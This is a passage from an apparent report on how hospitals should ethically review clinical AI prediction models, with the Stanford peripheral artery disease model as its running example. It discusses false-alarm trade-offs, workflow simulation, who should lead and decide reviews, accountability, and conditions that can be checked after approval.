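The lower threshold is better if nine false alarms per extra case are acceptable and worse if only three are. Both rows use the same model, patients and test, so better data would not settle which threshold to use. The lower threshold produces 3.6 extra false alarms for each extra case it finds, so reviewers only have to agree whether the number they would accept is above or below 3.6.

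The same reasoning applies to doing nothing or testing everyone. Using the model at its original threshold is better than doing nothing if people would accept more than 1.85 false alarms for each case found. Testing all 10,000 patients would be better still only if they would accept more than about 61 false alarms for each additional case found (8,550 ÷ 140).

The exchange rate between false alarms and detected cases also implies a risk threshold for testing. Someone who accepts nine false alarms per detected case should want to test anyone whose risk is at least one in ten, while someone who accepts only three should want a threshold of one in four.

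Net benefit doesn't account for limits on how many flagged patients a clinic can test or how soon, and it counts every case found as a full benefit, even when the patient gains nothing from the diagnosis. If only half of the 460 patients diagnosed benefit, the clinic tests 1,080 people without benefit to help 230, or 4.7 for each one helped. Trials may not show how many diagnosed patients benefit. In a trial of AI-based screening for peripheral arterial disease at UC San Diego, the primary outcome is the rate of new diagnoses and the secondary outcomes include new preventive treatment, so an overdiagnosed patient who starts taking a statin counts as a success on both measures.

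### Whose exchange rate it should be

*A Just Standard* reports a comparison by researchers at the UK Biobank, a large health study, of two ways to look for unexpected disease on the scans of 1,000 healthy volunteers. When a radiologist read every scan, there were 21 serious diagnoses and 158 false alarms. When radiographers, who operate the scanners, picked out suspicious scans for a radiologist to check, there were 5 serious diagnoses and 13 false alarms. Having a radiologist read every scan therefore found 16 more serious conditions but caused 145 more false alarms, about nine for each additional condition found. Many volunteers reported harm to their emotional well-being, their insurance and finances, or their work, and most of these had nothing serious. Any of the 16 people with an additional diagnosis would surely find nine false alarms acceptable, but a volunteer who lost insurance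 over a harmless spot might not.

Hospitals have a financial interest in where the exchange rate is set. In Stanford's projections, a significant part of the profit from the artery model would come from ankle tests on patients without the disease, and profit rose with the share of patients flagged. Callahan and colleagues noted that insurers might scrutinize this. A hospital that sets the rate alone therefore has a reason to set it high. Doctors may also favor a high rate, since they can be sued over a missed diagnosis but seldom are over a needless test.

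Patients bear the consequences of both missed cases and false alarms, so their view should count most. It is best to ask them before anyone knows their scores, when each of them could still be affected by either error. The question has to be concrete, such as "For every patient whose disease we find early, how many healthy people would it be reasonable to call in for a test?" Patients also need to know what the test involves, because a sensible person would accept more false alarms for a blood pressure reading than for an injection of dye.

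Patients will give different answers, which an average would hide. Their disagreement matters less where they can choose for themselves, and a patient who dislikes needless tests can decline the follow-up test. But she can't decline the phone call telling her she may be ill. Patients who lose their appointments to flagged patients have no choice at all, so reviewers should ask some of them too.

### What Stanford's simulation found

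Stanford simulated its workflow before putting it into a clinic. The team used APLUS, software that moves simulated patients through a clinic day by day. *Tutorial (PAD)*, part of the APLUS documentation, gives the settings. The data came from 4,452 patients with known diagnoses and scores from three models. The software drew about 35 patient visits a day from this group for 500 days.

The team compared two workflows:

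- **Nurse-led.** A central team of nurses reviews the scores of everyone who visits that day, follows up as many patients as it has time for, and refers them directly to a specialist.
- **Doctor-led.** An alert appears in the patient's record during the visit. A doctor who reads it can order the ankle test, treat mild disease and refer the rest to the specialist.

In most runs the specialist could see two patients a day, and a patient who had waited 30 days gave up and went untreated. The team scored each outcome as a fraction of a healthy year of life. A patient with moderate disease, for example, counted as 0.85 if untreated and 0.90 with medication. The team then calculated each workflow's benefit as a share of what would be possible with unlimited staff.

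In the nurse-led workflow, the benefit stopped growing once the nurses could follow up about three patients a day. Beyond that point, they referred more patients than the specialist could see, and the most accurate of the three models did barely better than the others. A hospital would have gained almost nothing by paying for more nurses or a better model, because it needed more specialist appointments.

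In the doctor-led workflow, if doctors read fewer than about 40% of alerts, sending an alert for every patient worked at least as well as using the best model, because the specialist had room for everyone who arrived. Accuracy began to matter when doctors read more alerts and the specialist had to turn people away. The nurse-led workflow did better than the doctor-led one when alert fatigue was high, even with few nurses, but worse when doctors read most alerts. APLUS cites studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts, which favors the nurse-led workflow.

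Several assumptions make the results look better than a real clinic's would:

- The specialist always chooses the best treatment.
- The nurses never tire of the scores, although Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that real nurses might.
- Doctors ignore alerts at random, so they are no more likely to read one about a patient who looks ill.
- A healthy patient who has the test and goes home untreated still counts as 1.0, so the visit, the bill and the worry cost nothing.

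The last assumption implicitly sets how many false alarms are acceptable for each patient correctly flagged. If a false alarm that ends with a normal test does no harm, any number of them is acceptable, and only the specialist's available appointments limit how many patients to flag. The values for each outcome came from clinicians and a published cost-effectiveness study, so patients did not set them directly.

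The simulated ankle test may also be too sensitive. Given the results the team assigned to patients with the disease, it would detect about 95% of them, while the test in the Swedish study detected 15% to 20%. The gap may be partly due to different definitions of the disease, since a scan picks up narrowing that no doctor has diagnosed. A reviewer should still ask the team to rerun the simulation with a less sensitive test.

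The finding about specialists holds despite these objections because it depends mostly on counting appointments. The artery clinic can do the same count by hand. Of 20 patients tested each week, about seven will have the disease. If the specialist can see five new patients a week, more than 130 people with a confirmed diagnosis will still be waiting when the last test is done.

### Fitting the calls to the appointments

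Stanford's model went live in May 2025 with an extra step in the workflow. *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) reports that patients with a high score first answer questions about symptoms, online or as they are shown to the examination room. Their doctor gets a notification only if they have symptoms. The questions take patients a few minutes and should spare many of them a test. This step also leaves out people without symptoms, who make up roughly half of those with the disease. Leaving them out is reasonable for now, since the evidence of benefit is weakest for them.

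Duke University's health system has piloted another way to save appointments, described by DIHI, its innovation institute. A specialist checks the records of flagged patients before the team discusses them. Reading a record takes a specialist much less time than seeing a patient, and patients whom the specialist rules out don't need to be told about the flag.

The artery clinic could also phone patients in batches, calling only as many as it can test in the next few weeks. A patient called in the first week but not tested until the sixty-fifth could worry about her arteries for more than a year. Calling in batches avoids this, but the clinic would then know for months that she may be ill without telling her. The delay is easier to defend if the clinic calls the patients at highest risk first, publishes how long the list is, and promptly tests anyone on it who reports leg pain.

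## Who should lead the review and who should decide

Someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each earlier diagnosis, and how long other patients can be made to wait while the artery clinic works through its queue. The doctors who proposed the model know the most about the disease, but they want the project to go ahead. An ethicist has no such stake but may never have run a clinic or worked with a table of test results.

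### Four roles

The person who leads the analysis chooses the questions, gathers the evidence and writes the report. Others supply facts, including the team proposing the model, data analysts, the vendor, the nurses who will make the calls and the patients who will get them. A person or committee with control over money and staff decides whether to approve the model, refuse it or change the plan. Someone must then answer for the result, explaining what happened and putting it right if the model harms patients.

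Suppose the surgeon who proposed the artery model fills all four roles. Without asking the nurses, the surgeon estimates that they can phone 1,310 patients, writes a report that relies on this estimate, and then approves the plan. If the calls fall months behind, the surgeon also decides whether that counts as a failure.

The people proposing a model should supply facts, but they should not lead the analysis or decide whether to deploy it, because they would be judging their own work. Whoever decides should also answer for the result, because a committee that never has to explain a bad outcome has little reason to read a report closely.

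### How hospitals arrange the work

At Stanford Health Care, ethicists lead the ethical analysis, and HEAL-AI delivers its report to the Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the tool goes ahead. At Mercy, a health system based in St. Louis, ethicists and mission staff instead helped design the process for checking AI tools against the system's values, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are approaching AI governance*. Designing a process takes less of an ethicist's time than examining every tool, but the hospital then depends on other people to apply the process well.

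In a second arrangement, embedded ethics, an ethicist works with the developers from planning to implementation. The ethicist Jeantine Lunshof worked this way for years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, a bioengineering center, where she joined lab meetings, helped draft research protocols and wrote papers with the scientists. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, see a need for this continuing involvement because many ethical problems appear only as an AI project develops. An ethicist on the artery model's development team could have asked in the first month why the training data counted undiagnosed patients as healthy. If that mistake is found only when a hospital reviews the finished model, the developers have to rebuild the model to correct it.

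Embedding an ethicist with the developers works only where the hospital can reach them. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records vendor, while 50% used models they had developed themselves. For a purchased model, the hospital could put an ethicist on the team that chooses the product. Either way, an ethicist who spends a year with a team may come to share its hopes for the project, so someone else should examine the model before patients are exposed to it.

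Many hospitals use a mixed committee. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, describe the one at Bryan Health. A central workgroup sorts proposals and decides which need a full review. Five smaller groups cover clinical matters, technology and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analytics, and each has its own 12 questions. The central workgroup then combines their findings into one risk profile for the team that will install the tool. This process brings in a lot of expertise and covers up to 60 questions. But none of the five groups specializes in ethics, and it isn't obvious which of them would ask whether patients should be able to refuse. Texas Children's has a similar council of clinical, operational, legal and information security leaders.

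A committee's scope matters as much as its membership. The UW Health committee described in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* oversees models that affect treatment, access to care or the use of beds, but not models with no clear connection to care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay. It also does not necessarily oversee AI in FDA-approved devices that the hospital cannot modify, such as software that checks photographs of the retina. Leaving out these devices saves time on checking accuracy, which others have already tested, but it could also mean that nobody asks about patients' follow-up appointments.

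In some places clinicians lead the review. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a US health system where a committee of radiology and information technology staff reported to the head of radiology and the chief information officer. The committee approved a system for running AI on scans, starting with a search for fatty liver disease. Although this was an imaging tool rather than a risk score, it raises the same difficulty. Radiologists can judge whether the software reads a scan correctly, but much of the follow-up is likely to fall on family doctors and liver specialists, whose departments had no seats on the committee.

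When the proposing team assesses its own model, a second check usually follows. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the team deploying a tool document its risks, propose safeguards and write the monitoring plan. A separate governance team then reviews this work, asks its own questions and reports to the hospital's AI governance body. If possible, the two teams should have no members in common. Rochester's screening form also starts with the project team's own answers.

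A study of grant applications to a US research program on AI and aging suggests why the second check is needed. Anna Wexler of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues analyzed how applicants answered questions about ethics. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools Before Use*, reports that the applicants relied largely on removing identifiers such as names to protect privacy, although others can often re-identify such data. Two-thirds promised extra protection for people unable to consent, but few explained how they would identify those people. These were proposals for research rather than hospital deployment, but the applicants knew which topics to mention and still left out a step the protection depended on. A reviewer from outside the project could have noticed the omission.

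### Who does this now

Among US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Only 57% had checked all or most of their models for bias. At another 21%, the respondent, typically the chief information officer, did not know whether anyone had checked. About half of the hospitals Chang and colleagues approached took part, so the true evaluation rates could be lower if hospitals with weak oversight were less likely to reply.

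The same survey covered who was accountable for evaluating the models. Hospitals could name more than one body.

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Committee for clinical decision support | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

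The survey had no category for ethicists or ethics committees, so it cannot show how many hospitals involve them. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one accountable body, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defense. The comparison holds only if each body has a different job. If four bodies are accountable for the same evaluation, each can assume that another has done it.

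The best figures on ethicists' involvement come from a survey about generative AI and may not apply to prediction models. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (Idnay, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports complete answers from leaders at 36 US research institutions. An ethicist took part in decisions about adopting generative AI at 13 institutions (36.1%), and an ethics committee did at 10 (27.8%). Seven institutions (19.4%) had neither, and the remaining six respondents were unsure.

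Ethicists or ethics committees were involved at 23 of the 36 institutions, but they weren't necessarily in charge. "Involved" could mean anything from having a vote to being invited occasionally. Cross-functional committees led the decisions at 80.6% of institutions and clinical leaders at 50.0%, with some respondents naming both. Ethicists are probably less common in ordinary hospitals, because these institutions belong to a research network funded by the National Institutes of Health, and 15 of the 36 respondents spoke only for their research program, not for a hospital.

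None of the institutions without a formal AI committee involved patients or community representatives, and clinical leaders more often led the decisions there. Having a committee does not guarantee that patients are included, but it seems that nobody thinks to include them when clinicians decide informally.

Even large academic centers have had little structure for reviewing models. Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* summarizes the interviews at 13 of them in 2022 and 2023, which found that few made equity a priority and that governance took three forms. Some centers had explicit procedures for reviewing models. Others were adapting the procedures they used for electronic records and older decision tools. At the rest, a single person decided which models to use, with no consistent requirement to evaluate them. That person may decide well, but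 the hospital has no way to tell, and it loses their knowledge when they leave.

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review of literature up to March 2026, identified 19 governance frameworks. These are proposals, however, and the surveys and interviews did not compare patients' outcomes under different arrangements, so the choice between arrangements has to rest mainly on argument.

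### What ethicists and clinicians bring

An ethicist's most useful skill is telling a disagreement about facts from a disagreement about values. When the artery clinic's staff argue over a lower threshold for group B, they may ask for more data. An ethicist could point out that they already agree it would find 50 extra cases and cause 180 extra false alarms, and that they disagree about whether finding those cases justifies the false alarms. Ethicists also have less to gain from approval. Michael Zimmer, who directs a center for data ethics at Marquette University, told Kusterbeck that ethicists can identify risks that the developers and IT teams who often make purchasing decisions may not see.

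Ethicists can also get the facts wrong. An ethicist who doesn't know that positive predictive value depends on prevalence may accept a vendor's figure from a hospital with sicker patients. Aucouturier and Grinbaum warn that members of research ethics committees who poorly understand an AI project tend to overestimate or underestimate its ethical problems. Overestimating them can delay a useful tool, while underestimating them can let a harmful one through.

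Ethicists also cannot stand in for patients. Michelle Mello explains in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Legal Risks and Rewards of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that HEAL-AI's patient volunteers raised problems and suggested solutions that its ethicists had not thought of. The volunteers also corrected some of the ethicists' assumptions about what patients would want.

Clinicians know things that aren't written down, such as which alerts their colleagues ignore and how long a difficult phone call takes. They also have to look after the patients the model flags. In Ulizio and colleagues' Texas Medical Center focus groups, one clinician asked what staff would do when a score crossed a threshold, and "how much are we willing to be wrong". Experience led the clinician to questions that reviewers need to ask.

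The clinicians most willing to work on a review are often those who proposed the tool. They may have spent two years on it, won a grant for it or promised results to their department. Even honest clinicians can give their own project the benefit of every doubt. They also more often see the patients the model helps than those who lose an appointment because of it.

Clinicians who will use a tool but did not propose it are a better choice. They can be skeptical, as another Texas clinician was when saying of Epic's model, "Everybody hates the sepsis alerts." A skeptic can be unfair too, but a nurse who must answer the alerts has a strong reason to find faults in the plan. The artery clinic could choose a family doctor whose patients the model will screen and a nurse from the team that will phone those patients.

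For most models, an ethicist should coordinate the analysis with a data analyst who can check the numbers, and clinicians from outside the team proposing the model should examine the workflow. The case for an ethicist leading is weaker when the main uncertainty is clinical, such as whether clinicians will lose skills by relying on the model.

### What an ethicist needs to learn

Lack of technical knowledge is the easiest of these weaknesses to fix. Zimmer says ethicists need to be conversant with ideas such as machine learning and data governance, but don't need to become computer scientists. They can learn from short courses or by joining research teams.

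Aucouturier and Grinbaum developed a three-hour session for research ethics committees and tried it in France and South Africa. Participants receive a two-page checklist and a glossary of 12 terms in advance. They spend about an hour on a lecture, an hour reviewing invented projects in groups, and an hour comparing results. One of the three projects is an AI system for diagnosing breast cancer across a hospital network, where doctors could lose competence by relying on it too much. Participants must pick out the serious problems in each project from the many they find using the checklist, because ticking every box can give a false impression that a project has ethical clearance.

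The participants' feedback helped improve the session, but it does not show that they reviewed real projects better afterwards. A hospital that copies the session for prediction models would also need a different glossary, because the 12 terms include "hallucination", "alignment" and "emergent capability" but not sensitivity, positive predictive value, calibration or threshold. The session could end with an exercise to check whether the ethicist can hold a useful conversation with a data analyst. The ethicist would get the four counts for the artery model and work out what share of flagged patients have the disease, and how that share would change at a clinic where the disease is half as common.

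### Approval without power

An ethicist's name on a report can make a model look acceptable even if nobody acted on the report. The surveys recorded whether ethicists were involved but not whether anything changed as a result, so they can't rule this out. HEAL-AI reports that it sometimes helps Stanford turn down a proposal, which suggests some influence. A published count of refusals and of recommendations that proposers carried out would be better evidence.

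Anyone judging whether an ethicist has real influence can check a few facts:

- Did the ethicist see the proposal before the hospital signed the contract?
- Does the report go straight to the people who decide, without the proposers editing it?
- Must the deciders explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation?
- Has a review ever led the hospital to refuse a model or substantially change a plan?

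If the answer to all four is no, the ethicist should think hard before signing anything.

Giving ethicists a veto would fix their lack of power but create other problems. An ethicist who refused the artery model would be deciding that some patients get a later diagnosis, without controlling the budget that might have made the model safe. The executives could also blame the ethicist for every refusal and stop weighing the arguments themselves. It is more sensible to let the ethicist pause a launch for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, until the deciding committee answers a serious objection in writing. The committee could still go ahead, but it would have to record its reasons.

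Financial pressure can also weaken a review. A developer in the Texas focus groups described a "vicious cycle" in which a hospital buys AI to become more efficient, has to see more patients to pay for it, and then lets validation and double-checking slip. An ethicist paid from the project's budget is particularly exposed to this pressure. The hospital should pay for reviews from a central budget, and pay the same amount whatever the reviewers recommend.

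Executives respond to what their employer rewards. Daly (2026), in *Putting Ethics Into Practice*, an article about Catholic health care, argues that ethical norms are "largely impotent" unless an organization writes them into job descriptions and performance goals. In Daly's example, a chief executive whose annual review includes patients' experience of AI has a reason to make others monitor it. Similarly, in the case of the artery model, a manager with a target for revenue from ankle tests but none for avoiding needless ones will probably find the ethicist's warnings about false alarms unpersuasive.

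### Whether an ethics specialist lets others stop thinking

The participants in the Texas focus groups wanted bioethicists on development teams. One developer compared ethics with computer security, which most teams leave to specialists, and said, "We will need people who think just about ethics." Others thought basic work on algorithms was too far from any application for a discussion of ethics to be productive.

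The comparison with security is only partly reassuring, because a security specialist can repair much of what a careless programmer leaves behind, but an ethicist who arrives late cannot easily change the outcome that a model predicts. Being able to leave ethics to a specialist also gives a team one more reason to put it off. Another developer said that teams know ethical issues will come but "are not ready yet" to deal with them.

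However, people won't necessarily think harder about ethics just because there is no specialist. *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* found that the few centers that made equity a priority did so mostly because of an individual's interest rather than the organization's priorities. The Texas study gives little help in choosing between the two dangers, since only one of its 19 participants was an ethicist and eight were developers. Neither study measured whether people think less about ethics once an ethicist joins them.

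A hospital can reduce the risk by having the proposers write the first draft of the review. They would state whom the model might harm, what they plan to do about it and what they are unsure of. The ethicist would then check the draft against interviews and data. The proposers should also present the ethical problems to the committee themselves, because a surgeon who has to explain to colleagues why 850 healthy people will get a worrying phone call is likely to think about that harm beforehand.

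Education can help too. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes how Mayo Clinic combines research on patients' concerns, specialized advisory groups and teaching on AI ethics and safety to try to change the culture of the whole organization. That is a good aim but hard to check. But reviewers can check whether the proposers' own draft named the main problems before the ethicist did.

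### Who answers when a model does harm

The Texas participants did not agree on who should take responsibility for an error involving AI. Most thought clinicians should, as long as they make the final decision. Some added that clinicians would be less likely to catch mistakes if they did not have to answer for them, and that patients need to know who is responsible for their care. The only bioethicist in the groups thought excusing the clinician would mean holding the AI responsible, which raised questions nobody was ready to address.

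Others wanted clinicians, developers, administrators and the health system to share responsibility. One clinician gave the example of a model that breaks six months after launch and leads doctors to prescribe the wrong thing. This clinician argued that the hospital is also accountable if it was not monitoring the model.

Both sides are right about different errors. A doctor can answer for how she treats the patient in front of her, but she cannot see that a software update has shifted everyone's scores. It makes more sense to assign responsibility by who could have prevented the error:

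- If a doctor ignores clear leg pain because the model did not flag the patient, the doctor is responsible. The hospital shares the responsibility if it let doctors believe that the model finds every case.
- If 300 flagged patients never get a call, the manager who runs the calls is responsible, along with the executives who approved too few nurses.
- If an update makes the scores less accurate, the vendor is responsible for telling the hospital about the change, and the hospital for checking its effect.
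- If the reviewers overlooked a gap between patient groups that the trial data plainly showed, they are responsible for a poor analysis. The committee that approved the model still answers for using it.

Shared responsibility becomes an excuse unless the hospital names the people responsible. At Duke Health, every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, who are accountable for its deployment. When staff flag a safety event that may involve AI, the two owners work with a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team to find the cause. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom comes from Duke's governance program, recommend that hospitals also appoint an internal technical owner for tools they buy, and reassign the role when that person leaves. The description of Duke's system comes from insiders, although Duke-Margolis, the health policy institute that published the work, held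 a workshop with outside experts.

Some of the Texas participants also wanted independent auditors. They feared that clinicians who had relied on a tool for years could no longer judge it without bias, and might miss faults they were otherwise best placed to notice. An auditor from another hospital would be independent but would need time to learn how local staff use the tool.

A hospital can name the artery clinic's medical director as the person who answers for the model, but that does not determine who is legally liable. An injured patient may still sue the doctor, the hospital or the vendor, and a court will decide which of them is responsible. Ulizio and colleagues note that the new Texas law on AI governance does not settle this question. The federal anti-discrimination rule, however, places its duties on the organization, so a hospital cannot pass them to a reviewer or a vendor by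 contract. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage staff from reporting problems, and Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider legal protection for organizations that share information about AI-related harm. Until such protection exists, reviewers should still record their concerns and ask the hospital's lawyers how to keep those records.

### A proposed division of the work

The table assigns responsibility for five of the main topics in a review. These assignments are a proposal based on the arguments above. They do not describe any hospital's practice, and nobody has tested them.

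| Topic | Lead | Contributors | Decider | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Ethicist | Data analyst outside the proposer team, patients from the groups affected, lawyer | AI committee | An analyst can measure the gaps, but choosing which gap matters is a value judgment, and the law limits the remedies |
| Consent and disclosure | Ethicist | Patients, clinicians who will explain the model, privacy officer, lawyer | AI committee | Clinicians bear the work of telling patients and may underrate the patients' interest in knowing |
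| Deskilling | Senior clinician outside the proposer team | Staff who will use the model, head of training, ethicist | Chief medical and nursing officers | Only someone who does the work can name the skill to protect, and these officers control the time for practice |
| Patient burden | Quality or patient-safety lead | Patients, staff who do the follow-up, data analyst, ethicist | AI committee, with the manager who controls the appointments | Much of the work is counting visits and delays, but patients should say how many false alarms are acceptable |
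| Accountability | Compliance officer | Clinical and technical owners, vendor, lawyer, ethicist | Chief executive or a named deputy | Only a senior executive can give people duties along with the time and authority to carry them out |

The proposers are not in the table because they supply facts on every topic. They should also see the draft report and be able to correct errors in it, but the lead decides what the report concludes.

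The ethicist leads on only two topics but contributes to all five, so is the natural person to compile the report. Problems often affect more than one topic. For example, a lower threshold for group B is a matter of fairness, but it also lengthens the queue, which an analyst working on only one topic might miss. One committee should still approve or refuse the model as a whole after the officers named in the table have settled their parts. Otherwise a model could pass all five checks without anyone considering the total burden it places on patients and staff.

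The AI committee needs at least two patient members, since a single patient among a dozen professionals may find it hard to object. It also needs someone who controls the budget for follow-up care. Committees often lack an ethicist as well. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes the American Medical Association's advice that hospitals start by making senior executives accountable. The article lists eight who are often involved, from the chief medical officer to the general counsel, but no ethicist. Those executives are suited to decide because they can command money and staff, but they still need an analysis from someone who doesn't work for the department that wants the tool.

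### Hospitals without an ethicist

Small hospitals have fewer people for this work and often less evidence to start from. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate predictive models on their own patients if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built models themselves, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). Still, Chang and colleagues found predictive AI at 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, and at half of critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote. An informatics leader at an academic center described evaluation as "almost a luxury" for places with more resources.

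The most important requirement is that someone outside the project leads the review and reports directly to the person who decides. This costs little. In a small hospital, the reviewer could be a patient-safety nurse, a member of the ethics committee or a doctor from another department, who can use HEAL-AI's free templates and take a half-day course. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*, HEAL-AI is also working on a playbook that groups tools with similar ethical problems, and it wants smaller institutions to be able to use its methods. With the playbook, a reviewer could start from the problems that other sepsis alerts have raised and look only for local differences.

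Several hospitals could also share an ethicist. If six hospitals each review two models a year, the ethicist would have 12 reviews, about as many as one team could finish in a year if it spent 30 days on each, one at a time. Sharing works best if the hospitals use the same records system, because many of their models will be the same. The ethicist would still need a contact at each site who knows how staff will respond to a model's output.

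Sharing data also helps small clinics estimate a model's sensitivity more precisely. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have artery disease, and the model flags 46 of the 60. The sensitivity is 76.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 86%. If ten similar clinics pooled their results and the model found 460 of 600 cases, the interval would narrow to about 73% to 80%. The model could still work badly at one clinic even if the pooled result is good, so each clinic should compare its own result with the total. Clinics can find partners through groups such as the Health AI Partnership and at vendors' user meetings.

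A small hospital can also do a modest check after launch. One of the academic interviewees suggested checking in a sample of cases whether the model led to the intended result, surveying the staff who use it, and periodically reconsidering whether to keep it. A nurse and a doctor could go through 30 flagged patients in an afternoon. This would quickly reveal if nobody was making the calls, but 30 cases cannot show whether the model is fair or improves health.

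When a model comes as part of the records software, someone at the hospital should have to approve it before staff switch it on. The hospital should leave the model off if it can't find a person outside the project to read the test results, or if the vendor has no results from similar patients. Patients then lose whatever benefit the model would have brought, and they may already have less access to specialists than patients in a city.

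Public support could reduce that cost. The researcher Paige Nong has pointed to the regional extension centers that ONC, the federal health IT office, once set up to help medical practices with technology. Similar centers for AI could employ a few ethicists and data analysts and lend them to hospitals that cannot hire their own. The hospitals would still have to decide for themselves, because a visiting ethicist cannot know local conditions such as how many nurses will be on duty next winter.

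## Turning the findings into a decision

A committee that receives an ethical review can approve the model, approve it with conditions, send the proposal back or refuse it. The choice depends on whether someone can fix the problems the reviewers found, and whether the fix has to come before the model affects patients.

The committee should approve a model outright when its remaining risks are small and easy to reverse, as with one used to decide who gets a reminder call. It should attach conditions when staff could detect a problem soon after launch and correct it before it does much harm. It should send a proposal back when the proposers could still obtain a missing fact, or when part of the plan has to change first. The artery clinic's proposal should go back because the doctors and the nurses each expect the other group to follow up patients who miss the test. Once someone agrees to do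 this, approval with conditions would be reasonable.

Reviewers are right to refuse a model when its purpose is wrong or when no practical change would make its benefits outweigh its harms. For example, no monitoring plan could have justified the request at Stanford to predict deaths within 24 hours so that those deaths would not count as hospital deaths.

When Stanford's assessors recommend against a proposal, they discuss with the proposers what changes might alter the recommendation, as Callahan and colleagues explain. This is fair and usually helpful, but it can lead proposers to treat every refusal as an invitation to try again. If no change would be enough, the committee should tell them so.

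### Writing a condition that someone can check

Committees are easily tempted to approve with conditions, because nobody has to turn down a colleague. The conditions then need to be ones that the project could fail. "Monitor equity" is not, because any amount of monitoring would satisfy it. A condition that someone can check has a measure, a limit, a date, an owner and a consequence. Here are two for the artery clinic:

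| | Patients already waiting | Attendance in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Median wait for a test among patients referred with leg pain | Share of phoned patients who have the test within eight weeks, for groups A and B |
| Limit | Two weeks longer than in the three months before launch | Group B no more than 10 percentage points below group A |
| Date | First Monday of each month for a year | Six months after launch |
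| Owner | Manager of the test appointments | Clinic's medical director |
| Consequence | Nurses stop phoning newly flagged patients until the wait is within the limit | The clinic offers evening appointments to all flagged patients; if the gap remains three months later, calls stop until the AI committee approves a new plan |

The limit should allow for chance. If the clinic gives flagged patients 20 tests a week, about 75 phoned patients in group B will have completed their eight weeks by the six-month check. If the true attendance rate is 80% in both groups, group B will break the limit by chance only about 2% of the time. If the true rates are 80% and 50%, the clinic will almost certainly notice the difference.

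Stanford's monitoring plan for its own artery model has most of the five parts. The data science team checks the model every quarter in the first year, named teams track each measure, and the data scientists must decide whether to keep, update or retire the model after certain changes. The limits are less clear. One trigger is a change of more than one standard deviation in the average of the model's yes-or-no predictions, but the plan does not specify whether that means the spread among patients or among months. If it is the spread among patients, a model that normally flags 13% of them, like the invented one, could flag up to 47% without setting off the trigger. If it is the spread among months, ordinary variation would set off the trigger about one month in three.

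The date also has to suit the measure. Stanford's model predicts a diagnosis within a year, so the team must wait 12 months to learn that a patient was not diagnosed. The planners therefore chose to rely on early measures, such as the model's sensitivity for patients diagnosed within three months.

The right consequence depends on how much harm stopping the model would do. Pausing calls from the artery clinic does little harm. Switching off a sepsis alert that nurses rely on could be dangerous, so a condition for that model might require extra staff to be in place before it is switched off.

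### Stanford's ethics report on its artery model

Callahan and colleagues published the assessment of Stanford's model for peripheral arterial disease with the confidential figures removed. The ethics assessors reported under the seven principles that Stanford uses:

- Responsibility: automated reminders can take on an authority nobody intended, and doctors may find them hard to challenge. It was unclear who would track the model's use, or against what standard.
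- Equity: the proposers wanted to reduce missed diagnoses in "non-white non-male patients", but most of the patients the model would screen were white. The design team needed to calculate whether there would be enough other patients to detect benefits or harms.
- Traceability: it was unclear who would audit the model or study where in the workflow to introduce its output.
- Reliability: the proposers had defined the pilot setting well. They had not established how common the disease was among the patients to be screened, tested the model's safety, or decided what a safety test would involve.
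- Governance: people might use the score in ways nobody intended.
- Nonmaleficence: flags could raise costs and lead to more procedures, such as cardiac catheterization (passing a thin tube into the heart), which can have complications.
- Autonomy: liability for bad outcomes was unclear.

The last entry does not address its principle, autonomy, which concerns patients' own decisions. The assessors wrote only about legal risk and did not discuss what patients should be told or whether they could refuse.

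A more serious limitation, which the assessors acknowledged, was that they had interviewed only the design leads and lacked the "perspectives of other stakeholders". They drew the possible problems from experience elsewhere in health care, and the only value collision they assessed was unintended uses. The review therefore lacked the comparison between groups that Stanford's method depends on. HEAL-AI now interviews patients and clinicians as well as proposers.

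The ethics pages also don't mention the conflict of interest in the financial projections, where much of the profit comes from patients without the disease. Elsewhere, the assessment's list of possible outcomes rates a false positive as "lowest cost" and gives bleeding from aspirin as the example, but the ethics assessors were worried about catheterization. Someone should have reconciled these two views of the harm from a false positive before the committee met.

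Three of the findings could have changed the decision. They included the unknown prevalence, which affects where to set the threshold, and the risk of extra heart procedures, which the hospital could have reduced with a rule for when to stop testing.

The third was the number of non-white patients. Suppose 30% of the roughly 1,400 patients affected each year were not white, and the hospital contacted a random half of the 1,400. Each half would include about 210 non-white patients. If the model raised their diagnosis rate from 10% to 20%, the hospital would probably detect the improvement. If the rate rose from 10% to 15%, the hospital would miss it about two times in three. A reviewer could have used this calculation to ask for a longer study or more clinics.

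The committee had much less to decide from the findings on liability and unintended uses as they were written. A recommendation such as "The score must not appear in records sent to insurers" would have been usable.

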